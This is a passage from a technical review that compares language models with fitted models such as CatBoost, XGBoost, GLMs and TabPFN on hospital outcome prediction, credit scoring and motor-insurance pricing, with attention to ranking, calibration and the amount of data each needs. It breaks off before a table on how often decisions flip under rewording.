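| CatBoost | 0.847 | 0.134 | 0.894 | 0.042 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| GPT-4 with five cases | 0.638 | 0.246 | 0.610 | 0.152 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.384 | 0.517 | 0.060 |
| GPT-3.5 with five cases | 0.512 | 0.477 | 0.608 | 0.078 |

CatBoost had a small advantage in predicting discharge because the researchers picked the 15 audit-log measures that were most useful to CatBoost. Few texts explain how file access relates to discharge, so the language models had little background knowledge to draw on. Neither point explains the 0.29 gap in AUC on intensive care, where the inputs were ordinary clinical facts.

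GPT-3.5's AUC of 0.517 on intensive care is close to random guessing, although its Brier score of 0.06 is almost as good as CatBoost's 0.042 and much better than GPT-4's 0.219. A model that gives every patient a risk of zero has a Brier score equal to the frequency of the outcome, so if about 6% of these patients went to intensive care, GPT-3.5 could have scored 0.06 by answering "no" every time. On discharge, a forecast of 50% for every patient scores 0.25. CatBoost did far better than that, but the only language model to beat it was GPT-4 with five cases, by 0.004.

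The Brier score, which runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), depends on how well forecasts separate patients as well as on calibration, so Brown and colleagues are mistaken to treat it as a measure of calibration alone. Their calibration curves are better evidence. CatBoost's curve lay almost exactly on the line of perfect calibration, and those of both GPT models were far from it. The curves support the conclusion that the language models were poorly calibrated, but GPT-3.5's Brier score of 0.06 does not show that it was better calibrated than GPT-4.

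### Diagnosis codes as text

In *ClinicalBench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test on MIMIC, a public collection of intensive-care records from the same Boston hospital. They turned the codes for diagnoses, procedures and drugs into words and gave the text to 22 open language models, eight of them specialised in medicine. The table compares fitted models with the 15 language models that had about 7 billion weights each and answered directly. The last row shows the best result among those 15 for each outcome.

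| Model | Length of stay, AUC | Death in hospital, AUC | Readmission, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.948 | 0.957 | 0.717 |
| XGBoost | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.692 |
| Logistic regression | 0.931 | 0.946 | 0.692 |
| Best language model | 0.848 | 0.873 | 0.498 |

All 15 language models had an AUC below 0.5 for readmission, so they tended to give lower scores to patients who were readmitted than to those who were not. This may be because about 12% of the patients died in hospital. If the readmission test included them, a model that scored the sickest patients highest would have given high scores to many people who could not be readmitted.

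Better prompts hardly helped, and the medical models did no better than the general ones. Fine-tuning improved predictions of death and length of stay, but most of the fine-tuned models still did worse than XGBoost. The fitted models did better even with 5% of the training data.

The data licence ruled out commercial models such as GPT-4, so the test covers only open models. Hospitals usually assign billing codes after a stay, so XGBoost's AUC of 0.96 for predicting death overstates how well it would do during the stay. Chen and colleagues trained the fitted models on rebalanced data, which inflates the models' risk scores. They measured only F1 and AUC, which don't assess calibration.

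They argue that their test overstated how well the language models perform, because real notes are full of abbreviations and inconsistencies. Later tests on real notes suggest the opposite.

### Asthma and missed scans at two children's hospitals

In two Canadian studies, language models learned from a hospital's own cases. Ooi, Mitsakakis and colleagues (2025), in *AI for pRedicting Exacerbations in KIDs with aSthma (AIRE-KIDS)*, trained models on 2,716 children who came to an Ottawa emergency department with asthma, and tested the models on 1,237 later patients. The models predicted whether a child would have another asthma visit within a year, or specialist asthma care, as 28.5% of the test patients did. Privacy rules excluded commercial models, so the team turned the records into text and fine-tuned three small open models on them.

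| Model | AUC | Threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.702 | 0.27 | 0.387 | 0.719 | 0.503 |
| XGBoost | 0.708 | 0.15 | 0.357 | 0.818 | 0.497 |
| DistilGPT2 | 0.699 | 0.05 | 0.638 | 0.170 | 0.269 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.609 | 0.06 | 0.370 | 0.528 | 0.435 |
| Llama 8B, medical | 0.582 | 0.05 | 0.452 | 0.216 | 0.292 |

DistilGPT2, a compressed version of a 2019 model, ranked the children almost as well as LightGBM, but its F1 was about half as high. Its risk scores were far too low. It gave only about 94 children a risk of 5% or more, and 64% of them had the outcome. Ooi and colleagues searched for the best threshold only between 0.05 and 0.99, and a lower one might have caught many more children with the outcome. They had recalibrated the boosted trees, which helps to explain why the trees' thresholds worked on later patients.

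DistilGPT2's ranking may also have been partly luck, since its AUC in cross-validation on the earlier patients was 0.587, against 0.666 for LightGBM. Flagging every child would give an F1 of 0.442, higher than the scores of all three language models and the hospital's current rule (0.334). A LightGBM model using only six facts about each child reached an AUC of 0.712.

Rafique, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting pediatric diagnostic imaging patient no-show and extended wait-times*, trained models on 138,658 scan appointments at a Toronto children's hospital and tested them on 16,277 later ones. Their language model, ClinicalBERT, an older type that classifies text and does not write it, predicted missed appointments with an AUC of 0.95, against 0.96 for XGBoost. Among the predictions to which each model gave a probability above 90%, ClinicalBERT was right in 59 of 64 cases and XGBoost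 in 89 of 96.

Both AUCs are probably too high because, for a missed appointment, the hospital's system stores the time when staff recorded the absence, not the scheduled time. Patients apparently missed 5.7% of afternoon appointments and 0.4% of morning ones, but part of that difference may reflect when staff do the paperwork. A model given the hour could use this pattern to predict absences in the test data, but a scheduler could not use it to predict future ones.

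In the same study, models predicted whether a wait would exceed an hour. Adding the doctor's free-text reason for the scan raised ClinicalBERT's F1 from 0.41 to 0.62, which Rafique and colleagues present as evidence for the value of context. But its AUC stayed at 0.82, so the text moved more scores across the threshold without improving the ranking. A random forest without the text had an AUC of 0.83.

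### Notes, columns, or both

Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ClinicRealm*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 and the Chinese open model DeepSeek-R1, without fine-tuning them. They gave the models the columns of a MIMIC record, the discharge summary, or both. The fitted models, most of them neural networks for medical records, learned from thousands of labelled stays. These are AUCs:

| Outcome | GPT-5, columns | GPT-5, discharge summary | GPT-5, both | Best fitted model, columns | Best fitted model, both |
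|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.813 | 0.976 | 0.920 | 0.943 | 0.956 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.657 | 0.863 | 0.738 | 0.825 | 0.822 |

On tabular data, GPT-5 did far worse than the fitted models. With the discharge summary it did better than them, but not all of that lead comes from prediction. In the death task, the summary was written after the outcome, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the task really tests document classification. They removed words such as "deceased", but a summary of a fatal illness still reads differently from a summary of a recovery. Readmission happens after the summary is written, so predicting it is closer to a real forecast.

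A fairer test of death prediction used only notes from the first 24 hours of the stay. DeepSeek-R1 had an AUC of 0.908 and GPT-5 had 0.898, compared with 0.880 for GatorTron, a clinical text model that the researchers fine-tuned on labelled notes. The test had 200 patients and 20 deaths, which gives each AUC a standard error of about 0.05, so the differences are too small to rank the three models. That is still a good result for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, which had seen no labelled cases from the task.

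Adding columns to the summary made GPT-5 worse on both outcomes, so a hospital should not assume that putting the whole record in the prompt gives a better score. When GPT-4o predicted death from columns, changing the prompt raised its AUC from 0.762 to 0.860. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* found similar instability in predicting death after a brain haemorrhage.

Whether notes help also depends on how much the columns already contain. *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* (Liu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) predicted which emergency patients would return within nine days and need admission, which happened after about 1% of visits. A language model first summarised the notes and columns, then made the prediction. At Weill Cornell in New York, Gemini 2.5 Flash with three examples reached an AUC of 0.746, slightly above CatBoost's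 0.723 on columns alone. At Vanderbilt, GPT-5 mini reached 0.789 and a logistic regression on columns reached 0.799. Vanderbilt's columns were evidently more informative, which left less for the notes to add. Its sample had only 106 returns, so the difference between the two models there could easily be due to chance.

The gain at Weill Cornell was small for the computation it took. The best set-up used about 17,600 tokens per visit, while CatBoost scored a visit in about a millisecond. (The paper's figure of 56,300 tokens per visit is the total for four separate experiments.) About 24% of Gemini's summaries contained at least one clinical fact that the record did not support.

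Language models sometimes do well on numbers as well as on notes. *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* (Matsumoto, Ishihara and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on the laboratory values, vital signs, medical history and brain scans of 175 patients with bleeding in the brain. GPT-5 and a fitted regression both had an AUC of 0.85. The regression had learned from only 352 patients, and medical texts discuss the main risk factors at length. A technician had also picked out the scan images that showed the bleeding. Small training sets and familiar risk factors favour language models here, as in the tests on general tables.

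### Are the medical probabilities calibrated?

Most studies of clinical language models focus on ranking and pay little attention to calibration, according to *CURA* (2026). The best results so far come from clinical notes. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, 2026) asked models 500 questions about what would happen later in a hospital stay, such as whether the patient would need dialysis. The answer was yes for about a quarter of the questions.

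| Forecast | Brier score | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same probability for every question | 0.200 | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b, as released | 0.199 | 0.127 | 0.699 |
| GPT-5, as released | 0.146 | 0.042 | 0.795 |
| gpt-oss-120b, fine-tuned | 0.145 | 0.040 | 0.799 |

GPT-5's Brier score was 27% lower than that of the constant forecast, and its expected calibration error was low without any labelled cases. The open model as released was no better than the constant forecast, but it matched GPT-5 after fine-tuning on 6,400 questions with the logarithmic score as the reward.

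These figures deserve some caution because the 500 questions come from only about 50 stays, and another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the questions and judged the answers. The average also covers many kinds of event, so errors on different events may cancel out. Turtel and colleagues work for the company whose software did the fine-tuning, and their comparison included no fitted model.

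Calibration was worse on tabular data. In the study by Matsumoto and colleagues, GPT-5 ranked patients as well as the regression but tended to underestimate their risk. In a net-benefit analysis, it was useful only at high decision thresholds, so it would not help a doctor who wants to act on a moderate risk of disability.

*TRIAGE* (2026) tested models on vital signs and laboratory values measured at irregular times. GPT-5.1 trailed GRU-D, a neural network for such data, by 47 points of PR-AUC on one dataset and by 7 on another. Without fine-tuning, gpt-oss-120b had an average ECE of 0.239, about twice its ECE on notes in the other study, although the two studies predicted different outcomes. The paper's own model had an ECE of 0.180 after ordinary fine-tuning, which reinforcement learning then cut to 0.038. The resulting model had a mean PR-AUC of 57.4, compared with 55.5 for GRU-D. A language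 model can therefore learn to make calibrated predictions from structured data, but only with the labelled cases that a conventional model also needs.

### Keeping only the confident answers

A hospital might accept a model's answer when its probability is high and send the other cases to a doctor. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer. It compared two versions of Jev with ten similar models and eleven language models on 8,742 cases from 15 medical datasets.

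On clinical judgments from written cases, such as choosing a diagnosis, Jev was right 75% to 77% of the time, and the best language model, Gemma4-31B, was right 80% of the time. On other text tasks, Jev was right 54% to 56% of the time when judging how urgently patients needed care and 59% to 60% on safety reviews such as finding errors in medical text, close to the best language models on both. On tasks with numerical measurements, Jev was right 36% to 39% of the time, compared with 58% for Gemma. It classified at most 28% of fetal heart-rate records correctly, while always giving the most common answer would have been right 53.5% of the time. On a balanced set of surgical patients, Jev's accuracy was 51.2%, about the same as random guessing.

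The researchers then kept only the answers to which Jev gave a probability of at least 0.9. They asked the questions both as one choice from a list and as a separate yes/no question for each option, with the probabilities rescaled to add up to 1.

| Form of the question | Share of cases kept | Accuracy on the cases kept |
|---|---|---|
| One choice from a list | 40–42% | 79–80% |
| A yes/no question for each option | 19–25% | 90–97% |

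If Jev's choice probabilities were calibrated, more than 90% of the answers kept would be right, so the probabilities were clearly too high. Separate questions gave much more reliable answers but left at least three-quarters of the cases for a doctor. The advantage shrank when Du and colleagues kept the same number of answers from both forms. For the most confident quarter of cases, accuracy was about 90% with the list and 90% to 92% with separate questions. For D3-27B, an open decision model, separate questions made the selection worse, so a hospital has to test both forms with its own model.

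Overall accuracy on the answers kept can also be high because most of them come from easy datasets. With separate questions, 70% to 78% of the answers kept came from two datasets on which Jev was right more than 94% of the time anyway. None came from the fetal heart-rate records.

Better calibration does not by itself improve the selection. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) compared Jev with GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI reasoning model that stated its probabilities as numbers. "Kept" again means a probability of at least 0.9.

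| Task and model | Accuracy, all cases | ECE | Share kept | Accuracy, cases kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, Jev | 74.8% | 0.063 | 52.9% | 93.4% |
| Exam questions, GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 0.146 | 93.2% | 85.9% |
| Difficult diagnoses, Jev | 59.8% | 0.105 | 17.3% | 75.9% |
| Difficult diagnoses, GPT-6 Sol | 82.4% | 0.084 | 71.1% | 91.1% |

On exam questions, when the threshold for GPT-6 Sol was set to keep about half of its answers, 94.2% of those answers were right, against 93.9% for Jev on a similar share. Jev looks safer at a threshold of 0.9, but what that threshold means depends on calibration. For a given share of answers kept, the number of errors depends on how well confidence ranks the answers. On difficult diagnoses, GPT-6 Sol was better in every column.

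Neither model was good at recognising that a question had no answer. When "I don't know or cannot answer" was the correct option, Jev chose it 10.5% of the time and GPT-6 Sol 8.6%. Jev did better when the missing information was a fact about a particular patient. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on whether patients' records met the entry conditions of clinical trials. On one of three datasets, Jev recognised 56.3% of the cases where the record lacked the answer, compared with 9.9% for Qwen Flash, a cheap language model. On the other two, the models' overall scores were about equal when each request held all the questions about a patient, and Jev cost about 70% less. Even on the first dataset, Jev gave a definite answer in more than 40% of the cases where the record had none, so staff still have to check its answers against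 the record.

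## What do tests in credit and insurance show?

Lenders and insurers keep much of their data in tables. They often wait months or years to learn whether a prediction was right, so a language model that needs no past outcomes is attractive for a new product or market. In a test on real loans, one such system ranked applicants about as well as statistical models fitted to one to three thousand past loans, and worse than models fitted to many more. The credit studies measured how well models rank or classify cases, but none tested calibration, which lenders need to set prices.

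### Turning regulators' warning signs into questions

The European Banking Authority (EBA) lists early signs that a borrower may be in trouble, such as payments 5 to 30 days late or rising debt at other lenders. In *JevRisk*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a scoring system on lists of this kind. Ordinary code checks each sign, and the decision model Jev then takes the results and the application as input. The system uses no labelled cases.

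Home Credit, a consumer lender, has published 307,511 real loan applications, and 8.07% of the borrowers had difficulty paying. The code computes seven indicators for each applicant, including early arrears, which means an instalment paid five or more days late. Where the European Banking Authority (EBA) sets no threshold for an indicator, the code flags roughly the most extreme 5% of applicants, such as those whose instalment would take at least 35.5% of their income. The prompt gives each indicator's definition, whether it is present or absent, and the number it is based on.

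Jev then answers two yes/no questions. One asks whether the applicant's occupation and income type, in themselves, make difficulty repaying likely. The other asks whether this applicant will have difficulty repaying. The score is the product of the two probabilities:

$$r=p_{\text{occupation}}\times p_{\text{customer}}$$

Jev can give different scores to applicants with the same number of warning signs. Two applicants each had one, a late instalment. A 53-year-old labourer, one year into the job, had made 5 of 19 payments late. Jev's answers were 0.36 and 0.52, which give a score of 0.187. A 35-year-old state employee in the police sector, 13 years into the job, had made 1 of 34 payments late. Jev's answers were 0.05 and 0.20, which give a score of 0.010. The labourer had difficulty paying and the state employee did not.

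Using code for the arithmetic improved the ranking. The full system had an AUC of 0.628, compared with 0.604 when Jev read the raw credit records instead, which also made the prompts almost three times as long. Counting the indicators gave an AUC of 0.587.

### How many labelled loans a fitted model needs

Yang and colleagues also tested the system on 2015 loans from Lending Club, a US lender. They fitted three kinds of statistical model to random samples of other loans, which for Lending Club came from 2013 and 2014. The table shows AUCs on 4,000 test loans per lender. "All" means 61,694 loans for Home Credit and 262,992 for Lending Club.

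| Lender and model | No labels | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Credit, JevRisk | 0.628 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Home Credit, logistic regression | – | 0.559 | 0.587 | 0.640 | 0.673 | 0.698 | 0.714 |
| Home Credit, TabPFN | – | 0.555 | 0.580 | 0.628 | 0.664 | 0.696 | – |
| Home Credit, boosted trees | – | 0.543 | 0.564 | 0.610 | 0.630 | 0.665 | 0.720 |
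| Lending Club, JevRisk | 0.651 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Lending Club, logistic regression | – | 0.571 | 0.594 | 0.629 | 0.653 | 0.664 | 0.681 |
| Lending Club, TabPFN | – | 0.571 | 0.597 | 0.630 | 0.656 | 0.667 | – |
| Lending Club, boosted trees | – | 0.552 | 0.570 | 0.591 | 0.609 | 0.636 | 0.678 |

With 100 or 300 labelled loans, every fitted model ranked applicants clearly worse than JevRisk did. On Home Credit, logistic regression and TabPFN matched JevRisk at 1,000 loans and were clearly better at 3,000, of which about 240 had payment difficulties. On Lending Club, both matched it at 3,000 loans, and only TabPFN was clearly better at 10,000. Boosted trees needed 10,000 loans on Home Credit and the whole dataset on Lending Club.

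The fitted models could probably have overtaken JevRisk sooner, because the boosted trees ran with default settings and the TabPFN version was much older than TabPFN-3.5. Yang and colleagues also withheld external credit scores from every method so that none had a ready-made answer. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but a new lender can often buy such a score and use it to rank applicants before it has any outcomes of its own. The practical alternative to JevRisk is therefore a bought credit score, and the study did not compare the two.

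Both datasets have been public for years, so they may have been in Jev's training data. Its AUCs are modest, though, so it probably did not memorise the outcomes.

Scoring all the Home Credit applications with JevRisk costs about $15, but JevRisk is much less useful to a lender that already has a large loan book. The 10% of applicants it scored highest included 19.6% of those with payment difficulties, compared with 29.3% for boosted trees fitted to all the development data.

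### Rating customers for money-laundering risk

The same system also rated bank customers for money-laundering risk, using synthetic data from the Canadian bank Scotiabank. The code checked for eight warning signs based on guidance from FINTRAC, Canada's financial intelligence agency, such as a single cash deposit of $10,000 or more. JevRisk had an AUC of 0.923, compared with 0.830 for counting the warning signs. TabPFN matched JevRisk when given 1,000 labelled customers and clearly outperformed it when given 3,000. Logistic regression and boosted trees clearly outperformed JevRisk when given 10,000.

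Bank analysts can review only the customers at the top of the ranking, where the fitted models need fewer labelled customers to catch up with JevRisk. JevRisk placed 49.3% of the high-risk customers in its top 5%. TabPFN placed 54.1% there after training on 300 labelled customers, about eight of them high risk, and 63.6% after training on 1,000. An isolation forest, which looks for unusual activity and needs no labels, placed 46.4% there, too close to JevRisk's result to tell which is better.

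The labels for money laundering are the bank's own risk ratings, not confirmed cases, so the high AUC does not mean that laundering is easier to predict than default. A bank presumably bases its ratings on facts much like those in Jev's prompt, while a default also depends on what happens to the borrower later.

### JevRisk's scores are not default rates

Yang and colleagues reported only ranking measures, so their results do not show whether JevRisk's scores are calibrated. They call the product of Jev's two answers a ranking score, and it would make a poor probability. If an applicant's true risk is 10% and Jev answers 0.10 to both questions, the product is 0.01.

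Jev's answer about the applicant may not be calibrated either. It gave the state employee a 20% chance of difficulty, although only 8% of all applicants had difficulty and this one looked safer than most. One case can't establish that Jev is miscalibrated, but it is a reason to check. For Lending Club, the question was whether the applicant's recent search for credit made difficulty likely, not what the probability of default was.

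A lender could recalibrate the customer answer alone, which ranked Home Credit applicants almost as well as the product did (0.627 against 0.628). Recalibration takes several hundred finished loans, and with 1,000 a logistic regression ranks applicants equally well.

### Fine-tuning on Chilean consumer loans

Beas and Díaz (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Credit Risk?*, tested older language models on anonymised consumer loans in Chile. The country's financial regulator published the study as a working paper, though the views are the authors' own. The data covered 10,000 borrowers, a tenth of whom defaulted within 12 months. The models received ten facts about each borrower, written as sentences and mostly about recent arrears and debt relative to income. Each borrower's score came from the token probability of the label the model predicted.

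The fitted and fine-tuned models each learned from data on 1,000 borrowers, half of whom had defaulted. The table shows selected results in percent. A random ranking would have an average precision of about 10%.

| Model | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 81.7 | 45.2 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 80.2 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 80.1 | 40.8 |
| Logistic regression | 79.1 | 39.3 |
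| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 78.9 | 37.7 |
| GPT-4o, best prompt | 75.3 | 28.9 |
| GPT-3.5, plain prompt | 69.3 | 23.3 |

Without fine-tuning, the language models' AUCs ranged from 66% to 75%, well below logistic regression's. Elaborate prompts hardly helped. The best of these results came from a prompt that included five labelled examples and covered 20 borrowers at once, so one borrower's score may have depended on the other borrowers in the request.

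Differences in the training samples explain much of why these results look worse for language models than JevRisk's. The Chilean sample had 500 defaults, about as many as 6,200 Home Credit applicants would include. On Home Credit, logistic regression was already clearly ahead when trained on 3,000 applicants. Both studies suggest that a few hundred defaults are enough for a fitted model to beat a language model that has seen no outcomes, at least when the data are ordinary credit columns.

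Fine-tuned language models nearly matched LightGBM, but they used the same labels and cost more to run. Beas and Díaz limited the training sample partly because of the cost of the commercial models. A Chilean bank would have far more data, since the regulator's records cover 16.8 million loans, and LightGBM could train on many more of them at little cost.

The balanced sample also distorts the scores of both LightGBM and the language models. Half the training borrowers defaulted, compared with a tenth of borrowers in the real population, so by Elkan's correction a raw score of 0.50 corresponds to a default risk of about 10%. The study did not test calibration, so its raw scores are not reliable default probabilities.

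### Forecasting corporate credit ratings

Loan applications contain little text, but companies publish long reports. In *Forecasting Credit Ratings*, Drinkall, Pierrehumbert and Zohren (2024) tested whether models could predict if a US company's credit rating would rise, fall or stay the same in the next quarter. The inputs were the company's accounts and past ratings, economic statistics, and the section of its official filings in which managers discuss the results. That section averaged about 13,000 tokens. The models learned from filings up to 2012 and forecast ratings in 2015 and 2016. The three outcomes were equally common in the data, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

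| Model | Numbers only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 52.8% | 38.1% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o, without fine-tuning | 31.4% | 49.6% | 40.2% |

XGBoost cannot take text as input, so a small language model turned each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. A program then sorted the sentences into 100 groups and calculated the share of each filing that fell into each group. XGBoost used those 100 shares as extra columns.

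GPT-4o read the text much better than XGBoost did, without training on past ratings. But adding the numbers to its prompt made its predictions worse, as adding columns to a discharge summary did for GPT-5 in the hospital tests. The models are from 2024, and a newer one would probably handle the numbers better.

In 69.9% of cases, at least one of XGBoost with numbers and GPT-4o with text was right. Drinkall and colleagues suggest that the two models therefore detect different signals, but this is weak evidence, because XGBoost and a random guesser would together reach 68.5%. XGBoost was wrong in 47.2% of cases, and a random guess would be right in a third of those. When the researchers gave GPT-4o's forecast and its probability to XGBoost, accuracy rose from 52.8% to 53.8%, no more than the 100 text columns achieved.

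The balanced data also make the task different from the one an investor faces. In reality, 93.4% of ratings stayed the same, so an investor needs a calibrated probability of a rare downgrade, which this test did not measure.

### Language-model embeddings in an insurance price

Insurers can use a language model to prepare data without letting it set a price. In *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models*, Blier-Wong and Kusmenko (2026) wrote a description of each French motor policy from nine facts, such as the driver's age, the car's power and the population density. An embedding model turned each description into one to four thousand numbers. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, compressed these to between 12 and 192 columns. A Poisson GLM then used the columns to predict the number of claims, and the same description always gives the same price.

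The measure of error was the Poisson deviance. If a policy had N claims and the model expected μ, its penalty is

$$D=2\left(N\ln\frac{N}{\mu}-(N-\mu)\right)$$

where the logarithmic term is zero if there were no claims. A model that expects 0.05 claims gets a penalty of 0.10 if none happen and 4.09 if one does. A model that expects 0.10 gets 0.20 and 2.81. The average penalty is lowest when μ is the true expected number, so the deviance works like a proper scoring rule for counts.

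Most of the deviance comes from chance, which no model can remove. The French policies averaged 0.053 claims each. If every policy had exactly that expected number, a model that predicted it would still have an average deviance of about 0.316. Differences between good models are therefore small, but Blier-Wong and Kusmenko note that a reduction of about 1% can be worth a lot of money across a large portfolio.

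The table shows the deviance on 100,000 test policies by the number of training policies.

| Model | 500 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, 48 ordinary columns | 1.2079 | 0.4961 | 0.3371 | 0.3218 | 0.3211 |
| GLM, 12 Gemini columns | 0.3659 | 0.3235 | 0.3180 | 0.3195 | 0.3194 |
| GLM, 48 Gemini columns | 0.5478 | 0.3322 | 0.3197 | 0.3174 | 0.3169 |
| GLM, 192 Qwen3-8B columns | – | 0.6794 | 0.3386 | 0.3153 | 0.3120 |

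The large gap at 500 policies is weak evidence about language models. About 27 of those policies would have a claim, which is far too few to fit 48 weights, so an actuary would use a simpler GLM. A GLM with 48 columns from a smaller Qwen model did even worse, at 1.837. The comparison at 2,000 and 10,000 policies is more informative, because the Gemini version with 48 columns also beat the ordinary GLM there.

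With 500,000 policies, the best embeddings lowered the deviance by 2.8%. The embeddings contain the same nine facts as the ordinary columns, so the gain must come from expressing combinations, such as a young driver in a powerful car, in a form that a GLM can use. XGBoost, which can find such combinations itself, reached a deviance of 0.3145 on the ordinary columns.

The lowest deviance, 0.3094, came from a GLM that used both the ordinary columns and embeddings from a small Qwen model, and it was 1.6% lower than XGBoost's. Blier-Wong and Kusmenko had fine-tuned the Qwen model on 10,000 other policies so that drivers with similar claim frequencies got similar embeddings. They chose among many versions using the same test policies, so the true advantage may be a little smaller. Six ways of writing the same facts in the descriptions gave deviances from 0.3206 to 0.3279, a spread almost as large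 as the gain from the best embeddings that weren't fine-tuned.

### Why a few claims teach a model so little

If a group of drivers has a true claim frequency of 10% a year, the insurer expects 100 claims in 1,000 policy-years, with a standard deviation of 10. The observed frequency could easily be anywhere from 8% to 12%, so the insurer cannot tell this group from one with a true frequency of 11%. A flexible model can treat such random differences as real.

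Actuaries have long dealt with this through credibility theory, which weights a group's own record by

$$Z=\frac{n}{n+k}$$

and gives the remaining weight to the average of the whole portfolio, much as target encoding does for merchants. Here n is the number of policy-years and k is the ratio of random variation within groups to real variation between them. If k is 1,000, the record of a group with 250 policy-years gets a weight of only 0.2.

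Richman (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models*, connects credibility to the way models improve with more data. He hypothesizes that GLMs do best on small portfolios, for example under 100,000 policy-years, because they have few weights to estimate. He tested several kinds of model, but not boosted trees, on a motor insurer's data with about 4.5 million records and 240,000 claims, where 95% of the records had no claim. All of them improved with more data, but at very different rates. For TabM, the neural network that did well on card fraud, each doubling of the data removed about a quarter of the error that more data could still remove.

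In the French results, GLMs with 12 columns did well on small samples, but the GLM with 48 columns did badly. This adds to the hypothesis the condition that a GLM is a safe choice for a small portfolio only if it has few columns.

Neither actuarial study tested a language model that sets premiums itself. In the French study, the GLM calculated every expected claim frequency, and Richman's tests included no language models. The results therefore support using a language model to prepare columns for a GLM, but not to set a driver's premium.

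### Why a price has to be right in every segment

Richman cautions that a better deviance does not by itself make premiums adequate, and that an insurer also needs to control calibration and bias. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 careful drivers with a true claim frequency of 0.08 a year and 10,000 riskier drivers with 0.16. The average claim costs 2,500, so the true cost per policy is 200 for careful drivers and 400 for riskier ones. The insurer's model predicts frequencies of 0.10 and 0.14, which puts the groups in the right order and gives the correct total. Ignoring expenses, the insurer charges 250 and 350, and its gain of 50 on each careful driver covers its loss of 50 on each riskier one.

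Then a competitor charges careful drivers 200 and riskier ones 400. The careful drivers leave to save 50, and the riskier ones stay. The insurer now collects 350 from each remaining driver and pays out 400, so it loses 500,000 a year. The errors that caused this loss raise the deviance by only about 0.0035 per policy, less than 1%, so an overall test could easily miss them.

Lenders that set interest rates by risk face the same problem. Language models are known to give probabilities that are too close together, as in the crash-report test of Jev. An insurer should compare predicted and actual claims separately for each group it prices, and a lender should do the same with defaults.

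A GLM fitted without a penalty guarantees this match on its training data for every group that has its own column. Replacing the ordinary columns with embeddings removes the guarantee, because no embedding column identifies city drivers or diesel cars. Using both sets of columns keeps it, and this combination also had the lowest deviance in the French data.

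## Does the same case get the same score twice, and can the score be explained?

A fitted regression uses the same weights every time, so a loan applicant who applies twice with the same file gets the same score. The weights also show how much each fact contributed. A language model reads the file as text, so details that have nothing to do with risk, such as the order of the columns, can change its answer. It can write out reasons, but these may differ from the facts that moved the score. A lender that refuses an applicant may have to defend both the score and the reasons given for it.

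### Accuracy on three table tasks

*Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, 2026) tested four decision models and three ordinary language models. The models classified 3,481 rows from ten public datasets, checked 2,000 claims against the tables they referred to, and looked for anomalies among 5,059 records from 20 sources. The prompts contained no labelled rows, though the anomaly prompts included statistics on normal records. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. All scores in the table are multiplied by 100.

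| Model | Rows, macro-F1 | Claims, accuracy | Anomalies, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 52.1 | 89.7 | 74.6 |
| Clef | 58.4 | 85.0 | 74.7 |
| Kev-27B | 55.2 | 88.8 | 81.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 61.2 | 78.7 | 80.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62.5 | 79.0 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.2 | 82.5 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.0 | 80.5 | 61.0 |
| Best fitted model | 80.0 | – | 78.8 |

The decision models, listed first, did about as well as the ordinary language models. Jev and GPT-6 Luna Decisions took about 0.1 seconds per row or anomaly record, compared with 0.7 to 1.6 seconds for GPT-6 Luna. On rows, none of them came near LightGBM, the best of eight models that Zhang and colleagues fitted to all the training data.

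They then added labelled rows to the prompts and gave the same rows to the fitted models. The last column uses as many rows as fit in each prompt, from 30 to 681.

| Labelled rows | 0 | 4 | 16 | 64 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 52.1 | 60.2 | 60.0 | 65.3 | 66.7 |
| Kev-27B | 55.1 | 59.0 | 62.7 | 69.3 | 73.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62.5 | 64.9 | 64.5 | 66.2 | 69.3 |
| Best of eight fitted models | – | 55.2 | 58.7 | 69.4 | 76.3 |
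| TabPFN-3.5 | – | 51.5 | 59.5 | 70.8 | 77.8 |

With about 64 or more labelled rows, fitted models match or beat every language model. Grushina and colleagues found that fitted models caught up earlier, between 16 and 32 rows, with smaller and older language models. The true threshold may be below 64 rows here too, because the ten datasets include the TabLLM test tables, which have probably been in many models' training data.

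### How often a decision flips

Zhang and colleagues sent every request again under up to 21 types of rewrite that kept the information the decision needed. Some changed the question, for example by reversing the order of the possible answers or renaming them A and B. Others changed the table, by reordering its columns or writing each row as sentences or as a JSON object, a format that puts each name next to its value. A decision flips if it differs from the model's decision on the original request. The researchers also sent the identical request twice, because some models vary even then. These are the shares of row classifications that flipped, in percent:

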